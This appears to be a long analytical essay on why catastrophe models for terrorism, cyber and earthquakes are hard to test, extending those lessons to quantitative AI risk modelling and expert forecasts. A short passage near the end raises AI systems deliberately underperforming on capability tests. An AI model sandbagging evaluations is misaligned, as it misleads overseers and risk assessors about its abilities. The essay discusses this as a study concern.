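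WTW's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of model land* (2024) considers an insurer that has a model and, a year later, suffers a loss with a very high return period. An insurer with great confidence in the model would attribute the loss to bad luck and carry on. If the model puts the loss at 1 in 200 years and the only alternative is 1 in 20, an insurer that was 99% sure of the model should still be 91% sure after the loss, while one that was 90% sure should now be slightly below 50%.

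### The power of a backtest

A backtest, which compares a model's stated probabilities with later events, also needs enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of catching a bad model. Suppose a model puts an event at 1 in 100 years when the truth is 1 in 25, and a regulator will reject the model only if it implied less than a 5% chance of at least as many events as occurred. Over 25 years, the regulator would need to see at least two events to reject the model. At the true rate, there is only a 26% chance of that, so the model would pass about three times in four despite understating the risk fourfold. The regulator would need roughly 200 years of data for an 80% chance of catching the error.

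An overstated rate takes longer to detect than an understated one. This regulator would need a record of 300 years without an event before it could reject a 1-in-100-year rate.

Measuring a rate precisely takes longer still. *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?* (Beauval, Bard and colleagues, 2008) gives the relative error in a Poisson rate as 1/√N, where N is the number of events. An error of 20% therefore requires 25 events. For ground shaking with a 475-year return period, a common standard in building design, that means about 12,000 years of recordings at one site. For an insured loss with a 200-year return period, it would mean 5,000 years of records.

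Seismologists can extend their records a little with precariously balanced rocks, which strong shaking would have toppled, but cyber modellers have no comparable physical evidence. The rocks limit how violent past earthquakes can have been, though Beauval and colleagues note that they don't show how often shaking of a given strength occurs.

### Why average losses are a poor test

Comparing a model's average annual loss with actual losses uses every loss instead of only the largest, but the model's average depends on events that will probably be missing from the record. The three-event model used earlier to illustrate return periods has an average annual loss of $85 million but a 61% chance of 20 loss-free years. If exactly one loss occurs in those years, the observed average is $50 million, $500 million or $2.5 billion a year, depending on which of the three events caused it.

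The number of years needed to estimate an average follows from the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of yearly losses divided by their mean:

Years needed = (coefficient of variation / acceptable relative error)²

For the three-event model the coefficient is about 15, so an estimate with a standard error of 20% would need nearly 6,000 years of losses. RMS put the coefficient for its terrorism model at almost six, which implies about 900 years, if terrorism stayed the same throughout.

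RMS therefore had a point when its *Principles of Model Validation* (2012), a guide to checking its US hurricane model, listed comparisons with short-period averages of industry losses as misleading. Karen Clark had used the same kind of comparison to criticize the firm's five-year hurricane forecasts.

The formula assumes that losses have a finite standard deviation. In some heavy-tailed distributions, very large losses are likely enough to make the standard deviation infinite. A longer record then improves the average much more slowly, because a single new loss can exceed all earlier losses combined.

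### How likely was an attack the size of September 11?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tried to make up for the shortage of large attacks by using data on smaller ones. Their database contained 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack of September 11, with 2,749 deaths, so that it could not influence the result. The largest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They fitted curves to the tail of the distribution, in most cases attacks with at least 10 deaths, and extended the curves to 2,749 deaths.

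One of the curves was a power law. In its simplest form it gives:

Chance that an attack in the tail kills at least x people = (x/10)^(−1.4)

Every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 25 times rarer. An attack in the tail has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. The database had 994 attacks in the tail, so the expected number on this scale is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

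For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard refitted each curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data, a technique called the bootstrap. They also tried two other curves, whose tails eventually fall faster than a power law's.

| Curve | Chance of at least one attack this large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, tail starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
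| Power law, starting point estimated | 35% | 18–67% |

Statistical tests could not distinguish between the three types of curve. A probability of 11% to 35% over 40 years implies a worldwide return period of about 95 to 340 years. The two ends of that range would justify very different premiums, but Clauset and Woodard asked only whether September 11 was a statistical outlier, and they concluded that it was not.

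Using only attacks before 1998 raises the estimate to 48%, partly because the database covered mainly international attacks until then and added domestic ones afterwards. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, suggest that the missing domestic attacks made large attacks look more common. A second database, which counts some massacres as terrorism, gives 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

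The forecasts depended even more on the assumed number of attacks. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For 2012 to 2021, the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 ranged from 4%, assuming 400 deadly attacks a year and the log-normal curve, to 94%, assuming 10,000 a year and the power law. At 2,000 a year, the chance was 19% under the log-normal and 46% under the power law. At that rate, a decade without such an attack would favour the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1.

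### Are small attacks evidence about large ones?

The journal printed six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve and varied where the tail began. The estimated probability was 9% if the tail started at 10 deaths (a return period of about 430 years), 1% at 50 (about 4,000 years) and almost zero at 100. They questioned whether all 853 attacks that had killed more than 10 people were really comparable to September 11. As an analogy, they pointed out that most extreme rainfall in the southern United States comes from tropical storms, so ordinary thunderstorms are doubtful evidence about it.

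Mohler (2013) had a similar objection. The power law gave bombings a 37% chance of producing an attack on this scale, but it fit the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. A separate curve for bombings with at least 80 deaths reduced the chance to about 4%. He also calculated that, under the overall power law, the deadliest attack in the record had a 1% chance of killing about 37,000 people or more, and asked whether guns or knives could kill that many.

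Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* that flexible curves can overfit when the tail contains so few attacks, and that researchers had proposed mechanisms that would produce a power law. They conceded that statisticians have no clear way to choose between curves fitted to different amounts of data. Reich and Porter had data on only 33 attacks that killed more than 100 people, so their near-zero estimate deserves no more trust than the 35% estimate.

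Even the stated intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) applied the same bootstrap to simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained that probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

The disagreement is mainly over whether the same process produces small and large attacks. If it does, thousands of small attacks are evidence about large ones, and Clauset and Woodard can reasonably point to the smooth distribution of attack sizes. If large attacks need a different kind of organisation, the small ones add little. The distribution is smooth only up to about 500 deaths, and September 11 was more than five times as deadly. The study is a good reason not to call such an attack impossible, but an insurer could not use it to set a price, especially as it gives no locations or dollar losses.

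Gill (2013) doubted that four decades of terrorism could be treated as one process, because the groups that dominated Western Europe in the 1970s had mostly disappeared by the end of the period. White (2013) used the assassinations of US presidents to illustrate the danger of extrapolating from a short history. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster that year would have expected none over the next 40 years, but there were three by 1901. By White's calculation, someone who extrapolated from that period in 1902 would have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one. Even the rule of three would have given the 1864 forecaster an upper bound of 4% a year, based on 75 years without an assassination, and the rate over the next 37 years was about 8%. Chance and the Civil War may each explain some of the difference.

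### Pooling perils and countries

If three perils have each gone 25 years without an event, an analyst can pool them as 75 years of data. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 4% a year for their average rate. One peril could still have a rate near 12% if the other two were close to zero, so the 4% limit does not apply to each peril separately.

Pooling does avoid overstating the upper bound on the combined rate. Adding up three separate bounds of 12% would give 36% a year, but no event of any kind happened in those 25 years, so the correct bound is still 12%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way.

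Pooling 25 years of losses from 20 countries provides 500 years of evidence only if the countries' losses are independent. COVID-19 reached all of them at once, and a computer worm could do the same, so for perils like these there are still only 25 years of evidence. Terrorist attacks are more local, although an attack in one country can lead police in another to change what they do.

Pooling would be more promising as a way to test modellers as a group. If 40 models of unrelated perils had each stated a 100-year loss 25 years ago, actual losses should have exceeded those figures about ten times in total. A total of two, or of 25, would be strong evidence of a shared bias. The test is possible only if vendors put their figures on record at the time.

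### Testing parts of a model, and frequent events

The Actuaries Institute advises testing a model component by component, which lets an insurer check damage estimates and policy terms against everyday claims without waiting for a catastrophe. But this does little to test the estimated frequency of the largest events, the component with the least data. Moderate errors in several components can also multiply. If a cyber model overstates the rate of attacks, the number of firms hit per attack, the cost per firm and the insured share by 50% each, its average loss will be about five times too high.

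Beauval and colleagues prefer to test a model's final output, because it depends on the inputs in a complicated way. At a site in the Alps, the individual earthquake sources contributing to a given level of shaking had recurrence intervals of about 6,000 to 400,000 years, whether the shaking had a return period of 100 or 10,000 years. Checking the rate of one kind of earthquake would not have been enough to check the hazard there.

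But Beauval and colleagues could test predictions mostly for harmless shaking. French stations had recorded enough to estimate rates to within 30% at best, and only for accelerations up to a thousandth of gravity. In Greece and California, longer records and more earthquakes allowed estimates up to a tenth of gravity. The researchers left open whether success at low levels would carry over to shaking that destroys buildings.

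The same doubt applies to scoring experts on frequent events. When an expert gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. If two in ten happen instead, 100 independent forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the error. For events given a 0.5% chance, even 600 independent forecasts without a single event would only just begin to suggest that the expert was too pessimistic. Scores on frequent events can help identify experts who are careless with probabilities, but they can't establish that someone who is good at predicting next year's ransomware claims also knows how often a worm will cripple thousands of firms.

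### Rival models

A few years without a large loss provide only weak evidence for choosing between rare-event models. In CyberCube's model, a cyber loss of about $25 billion or more has a 2% chance of occurring each year, while in Moody's the chance is less than 0.5%. Ten years without such a loss would favour Moody's by at most about 1.2 to 1, and reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take more than a century without one. A single such loss would be stronger evidence, favouring CyberCube by at least 4 to 1.

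Comparing rival models is more useful for finding out why they disagree. If most of the gap comes from one assumption, such as how many firms share a cloud provider, modellers may be able to check it directly within months. Once they have checked everything they can, they may find that the remaining disagreement is entirely about attackers' intentions, which nobody knows.

### Near misses and counterfactual disasters

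Gordon Woo of RMS would extend the record by asking how past events might have turned out worse. In the procedure set out by Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, a modeller takes each historical event, lists alternative outcomes with their losses, and gives each outcome a probability. Adding up the probabilities of all outcomes above some loss, and dividing by the length of the record, gives a yearly rate:

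Rate of losses of at least L = (sum of probabilities of all outcomes costing L or more) / years of record

If a foiled plot is weighted by its chance of success, it counts as a fraction of a disaster instead of zero. Woo estimates that the 2006 plot to blow up as many as seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives had about an 8% chance of success. In 1994, Algerian hijackers planned to fly a plane into the Eiffel Tower, but French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo estimates at least a 10% chance that the informant would have failed.

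The method is most convincing when the probability of the changed detail is known. Superstorm Sandy reached Boston at low tide in 2012, and up to 6% of the city could have flooded if it had arrived at high tide. An analyst can use tide tables to calculate how often a storm will coincide with high tide, but has no similar source for how often an informant will expose a terrorist plot.

Even Woo's more systematic figures depend on judgement. He estimates that Western police have a 26% chance of stopping a lone plotter and a 95% chance of stopping a group of ten. His figures for all the group sizes in between closely match a rule in which each extra plotter multiplies the chance of escape by 0.74. If the multiplier were 0.8 rather than 0.7, a group of ten would escape 11% of the time instead of 3%, and the estimated rate of large attacks would be almost four times as high.

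Hindsight also makes these estimates hard to judge. The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat had not erupted since 1630, but it had three periods of unrest in the century before its 1995 eruption. Woo treats these as failed eruptions and estimates a baseline rate of about 1% a year, which implies that unrest had about a one-in-three chance of becoming an eruption. The rule of three, applied to 365 quiet years, would have given an upper bound of 0.8%. The higher figure looks better now, but Woo published it after the volcano had destroyed the island's capital. Woo and Johnson similarly argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk* that imagining a worse version of the coronavirus disease MERS in 2015 would have prepared the world better for COVID-19. They may be right, but modellers in 2015 could have imagined many other disasters that have not happened since.

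A modeller who considers only worse outcomes will also overstate the rate. The September 11 attacks might have failed, so a fair count would give them a weight below one too. The modeller also can't simply add imagined disasters to real ones, because an attack on the Eiffel Tower would have changed what followed. Woo thinks it might have led to new hijacking rules that kept attackers out of cockpits years before September 11.

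Many near misses never enter a database. Gill points out that terrorism data consist mostly of attacks that took place, because plotters cancel some attacks and governments sometimes have reasons not to report those they stop. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* says there is no database of near misses in which one disaster could have set off another.

### How a backtest goes wrong

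A loss record that starts with the disaster that prompted the model, as September 11 prompted the terrorism models, will overstate how often such disasters happen. If the true rate is 1 in 200 years, one disaster followed by 24 years without one gives an estimated rate of 1 in 25, which is eight times too high. Leaving the disaster out would discard real evidence, so it is better to keep it and also include the years without one that came before it, as far back as conditions were comparable.

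Frequent revision also makes a model hard to test. If a vendor replaces its model every three years, each version has at most three years of outcomes, and three years without an event only rule out rates above about one a year. Grewal and Cartagena observe that opaque judgements in vendors' cyber models already make it hard to explain why results change between versions. Revising a model after a miss is often right, but the vendor should keep the old forecast and score it. Outsiders could test the 2006 hurricane forecasts because they covered a fixed five-year period.

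Growing exposure makes a record less informative than its length suggests. Suppose the chance of a large cyber loss rises in proportion to the amount of insured business, and that business doubles every five years. Then 25 years without a large loss provide only as much evidence as about seven years at today's level, and the upper bound on today's rate is 43% a year instead of 12%. Changes in behaviour are harder to adjust for. Schoenberg (2013) notes that predictions about people can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If a model persuades owners to protect their buildings and no attack follows, the forecast may look too high because the protection deterred an attack.

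Finally, vendors often test their own models, as RMS did when it reported that near misses matched its attack rate. If a vendor could try ten independent comparisons, each with a 20% chance of looking good by luck, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did. To repeat the test, an outsider needs the model version, event rates and insured exposure from before the outcome, but vendors usually treat at least the first two as trade secrets.

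## How far should this record shape confidence in numerical estimates of AI risk?

People who model AI risk have the same problem as the first terrorism modellers, because the disasters that worry them most have not happened. They have also adopted many of the same methods, including expert panels, lists of scenarios and simulation. The insurance record gives good reason to distrust the absolute size of their estimates, but less reason to distrust comparisons between safeguards within a single model.

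### How an AI risk model works

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method from the research organisation SaferAI. The modellers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They then split each scenario into factors that an expert could estimate:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

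An attacker has to complete every stage, such as breaking into a network and then moving through it, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage. In the third step, the modellers estimate each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. In the fourth, they choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure what an AI system can do. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a program repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

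Errors in the estimates for each stage of an attack multiply, as they do in a catastrophe model. If an attack has seven stages and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 21% of the time. If each stage has a 90% chance, the attack succeeds 48% of the time, so experts who overestimated every stage by ten percentage points would more than double the estimated harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Only some of its inputs are measurements.

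| Input | Where it comes from | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| The nine scenarios | Existing lists of attackers and targets, past incidents, advice from four experts | Mostly judged |
| Each factor without AI | Incident data and case studies, with one expert reviewing each scenario | Partly measured |
| What the AI can do | Scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each | Measured |
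| How that ability changes each factor | Nine human experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the other eight | Judged |
| Attackers' access to the AI | Complete access | Assumed |
| Defenders' response to AI | Left out | – |

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required about 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts with different backgrounds.

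In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases the human experts' estimate of AI's effect on total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The benchmark score is the most exact number in the calculation, but the result depends mainly on what people, or an LLM imitating them, infer from it about crime.

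### Applying the four tests

The main reason for caution about frequency estimates comes from terrorism models. The Congressional Budget Office published an expected yearly loss without the attack rates behind it, so outsiders could not tell how many years with few losses would be evidence that the estimate was too high. The AI cyber models are easier to check because they estimate each factor separately, and because phishing and ransomware are common enough to compare with the estimates within a year or two. But attackers don't report how many of them there are or how often they fail, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities than about the chance that a stage of an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological weapons attacks sets only an upper bound on their frequency. The method therefore offers some protection against wrong frequency estimates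 for common crimes, but very little for rare catastrophes.

The leading terrorism models left out truck attacks, and some cyber models left out accidents like the CrowdStrike outage. AI modellers could easily repeat both mistakes. Murray and colleagues list attackers, targets and methods that allow 560 combinations, which they cut to a handful partly by favouring attacks that have been common in the past. Modellers who use this kind of network normally add a "leak" term to allow for routes to harm they have not thought of, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

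They acknowledged that AI might create new kinds of attack, including attacks by AI agents, but expected these to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. All nine of their cyber scenarios start with a human attacker, so nothing in the event set resembles an AI agent breaking into outside systems without anyone telling it to.

Insurers' record on severity is also a reason for caution. Two cyberattacks in 2023 and 2024 differed by a factor of more than 200 in insured loss per affected organisation. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the average damage per attack and a range around that average, and they concede that this probably understates total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage. If 999 in 1,000 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $5 billion, the average is about $6 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say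 $1 million. With 100 successful attacks a year, about nine years in ten would pass without a $5 billion attack, and the expert's estimate would seem right. The researchers recommend modelling the extremes separately but have not yet done so.

COVID-19 is the clearest example of how responses can change losses, because governments closed businesses to reduce deaths and so caused losses that pandemic models did not cover. AI cyber models measure economic damage instead of insured loss, so modelers don't have to predict how a court will read a policy, but responses can still make their estimates wrong. Murray and colleagues assume that AI companies' safeguards fail completely, and they do not model how defenders would adapt. Both choices push the estimate up, while the missing scenarios and neglected extremes push it down. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a regulator should not treat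 the result as either a worst case or a minimum.

### What AI modellers can test, and what changes too fast

AI modellers can run experiments that terrorism modellers could not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them.

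The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the LLMs of mid-2025, but it does not show that they had no effect. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with LLMs also got further through most of the procedures. A modeller could use this range in place of an expert's guess about how much AI helps a novice, but would still need a separate estimate of how many people want to make a virus.

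Murray and colleagues also tested the expert review by secretly altering three of the 12 probabilities in a draft before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but it provides little evidence about whether the other nine probabilities were right.

AI developers could also keep a better record of near misses than RMS had for terrorism. RMS could not count plots that police never discovered, but a developer knows how many tests it has run and could calculate how often its models behaved dangerously in them. Estimating a rate of serious harm from those results would still require judging what the models would have done outside a test.

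The biggest disadvantage in estimating AI risk is that AI changes so quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, according to Murray and colleagues, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Hong and colleagues published their trial about six months after it ended, so it described AI that was already out of date. Earthquake modellers can wait decades for more data because faults stay much the same.

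Attackers change their methods. The ransomware group Clop used to both lock and steal victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. AI systems may also adapt, by deliberately performing below their ability in tests. Every scenario that relies on those tests would then understate the risk. Murray and colleagues think the chance of such an error, or of testers failing to bring out a system's full ability, could outweigh every other uncertainty in a model.

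Policy limits cap what an insurer can owe, however badly its model performs, but no such limit applies to a society's losses from an AI catastrophe. The expected harm may therefore depend almost entirely on extreme outcomes, which these models handle worst.

### Expert forecasts that can already be scored

No forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe can usefully be scored yet. But AI risk models depend on how fast AI improves and how much it helps novices, and some forecasts of each can be checked against known outcomes.

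The questions in the table come from three studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, which included the mathematics question. The virology question comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

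| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| When will AI match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test? | Mostly after 2030 | By April 2025 |
| What share of novices will complete the core laboratory tasks with the internet alone? | 12% | 6.6% |
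| What share will complete them with LLMs as well? | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests but overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The laboratory error is too large to be due to chance, since a 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the LLM group instead of four. This error matters more for AI risk models, because in their fifth step experts make the same kind of inference from a test score to success in the real world.

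Virologists made the worst predictions. The median virologist expected 40% of the LLM group to succeed, while the median superforecaster expected 16%. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence against relying on specialists, but it is a reason to include some skilled forecasters.

The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on a test. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked a different panel about 2028, the median was again 0.3%, even though their definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels may simply have disagreed,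 but people may also raise their estimates less after AI passes a test than they predicted they would.

The middle half of the answers in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among respondents who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An uneventful 2028 will not show who was right, because it would be only about 1.01 times as likely if the risk were 0.3% as if it were 1.5%.

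Forecasters' past accuracy does not show whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe either. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the 38 questions with known answers did not share a particular view of long-term risks. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

Some much higher estimates can be checked in 2031. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. The panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if current trends continued. The survey's examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

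These 18 figures do not give one overall probability, because that depends on how far the areas overlap. With a 10% chance of catastrophe in each area, the chance of at least one would be 85% if the areas were independent, but could be as low as 10% if a single event would cause harm in all 18. The overlap also affects any later scoring. Five years without a catastrophe would favour a 1% chance in each area over a 10% chance by 5.6 to 1 if the areas were independent, but by only 1.1 to 1 if they all depended on the same event. Asking the experts now how far the areas overlap would make it easier to learn from the result.

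### Safety limits, broad bands or rankings?

The case for putting numbers on AI risk is strongest where a regulator has to set a limit on acceptable risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that numbers make it easier to compare AI with other hazards, to find the stage of an attack where a safeguard would help most, and to correct a model when new data arrive. They suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Nuclear regulators already use probabilities in this way, alongside pass-or-fail tests of whether a reactor can survive particular accidents.

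The insurance record is better evidence for setting limits than for trusting the probabilities behind them. European regulators' test of whether life insurers could survive a severe pandemic was useful even though nobody knew how often one would occur.

A limit on the yearly probability of a disaster is much easier to get wrong. Suppose a regulator allowed at most a 1% yearly chance of a $25 billion cyber loss. The same insurance market would exceed that limit under CyberCube's model but meet it under Moody's. An AI developer that chose its own model would have an incentive to pick one that gave a low estimate, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would not notice the bias. Regulators would need to specify the model or require results from several.

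Others think precise numbers do more harm than good when so little is known. Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI, prefer broad probability bands for new or very rare events, according to Touzet and colleagues. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not use probabilistic assessments to certify submarines, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

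The 200-fold spread in the outbreak forecasts and the five-year hurricane forecasts of 2006 support this view. But bands would not have helped with truck attacks or flooded factories in Thailand, because modellers have to think of a scenario before they can assign it a band. Refusing to estimate is also risky. Before September 11, insurers without a terrorism model still had to set a price, and most charged nothing. SUBSAFE can rely on inspections and tests of a hull instead of estimates. AI developers understand too little about how their systems work to offer an equivalent guarantee, although Touzet and colleagues want research to make that possible.

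Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their own cyber modelling, but think the models can help people set priorities and find exactly where experts disagree. These uses fit the insurance record best. Terrorism models could help an underwriter compare two buildings even if the attack rate was wrong, and Guy Carpenter could trace much of the disagreement between three cyber models to two assumptions.

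But rankings can also be wrong. A ranking of street defences based on the main terrorism models would have given barriers against trucks no value. In the AI cyber models, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies appeared less dangerous when attackers had the AI of late 2025. The researchers think this happened partly because the experts simulated by an LLM gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. A government that ranked threats by these results might neglect espionage because of a quirk in how the LLM estimates uncertainty.

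Comparisons are safer when the same experts estimate the risk of one scenario with and without a safeguard. Williams and colleagues asked experts to imagine that AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. Their median estimate of epidemic risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Even if both figures were ten times too high, the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. But the comparison also fails if the experts have misjudged how an attacker would obtain the virus.

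### What to publish with an estimate

If a developer estimates that its new model will add an average of $300 million a year to the cost of ransomware attacks on small companies, a regulator would learn more from a range of $50 million to $2 billion than from the average alone, especially if the developer also gave the chance of exceeding some larger amount. The developer should show how much of the range comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. More data might settle disagreements about how often a stage of an attack succeeds, but probably not about how many people will turn to crime.

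The developer should also publish the event set, including scenarios it considered and dropped, and add an allowance for scenarios it missed. If its modellers think the event set covers two-thirds of the added harm, the central estimate becomes $450 million. The two-thirds would be a guess, but almost certainly a better one than assuming that nothing was missed.

Developers should publish results from at least one rival model beside their own. For the cyber scenarios, they could simply report the human and simulated experts' answers separately. If the two differ by a factor of ten, that gap is the most useful finding, and averaging would hide it. An outside team should also choose its own scenarios, because two models that share an event set will both miss any event left out of it.

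The last item is a dated list of results that would force a revision. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures showed no effect, its estimates and variables would need review. They also plan to register predictions before trials of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. One of their current models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal files once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. To test this properly, they would need to specify the size of the rise, the deadline and the data source. A rise would be weaker evidence for the model than no rise would be against it, because other changes could also increase attacks.

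A few quiet years cannot provide such a test for an epidemic or another rare catastrophe, so the list has to rely on results that arrive sooner. A developer could commit to revising its estimate when an AI system completes a task harder than any the experts considered, or when an incident resembles nothing in the event set. Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts that could serve as a rule for the laboratory trial. Their respondents expected 7% of novices with LLMs to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026. If 25% succeeded with LLMs and only 5% without, the respondents' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.
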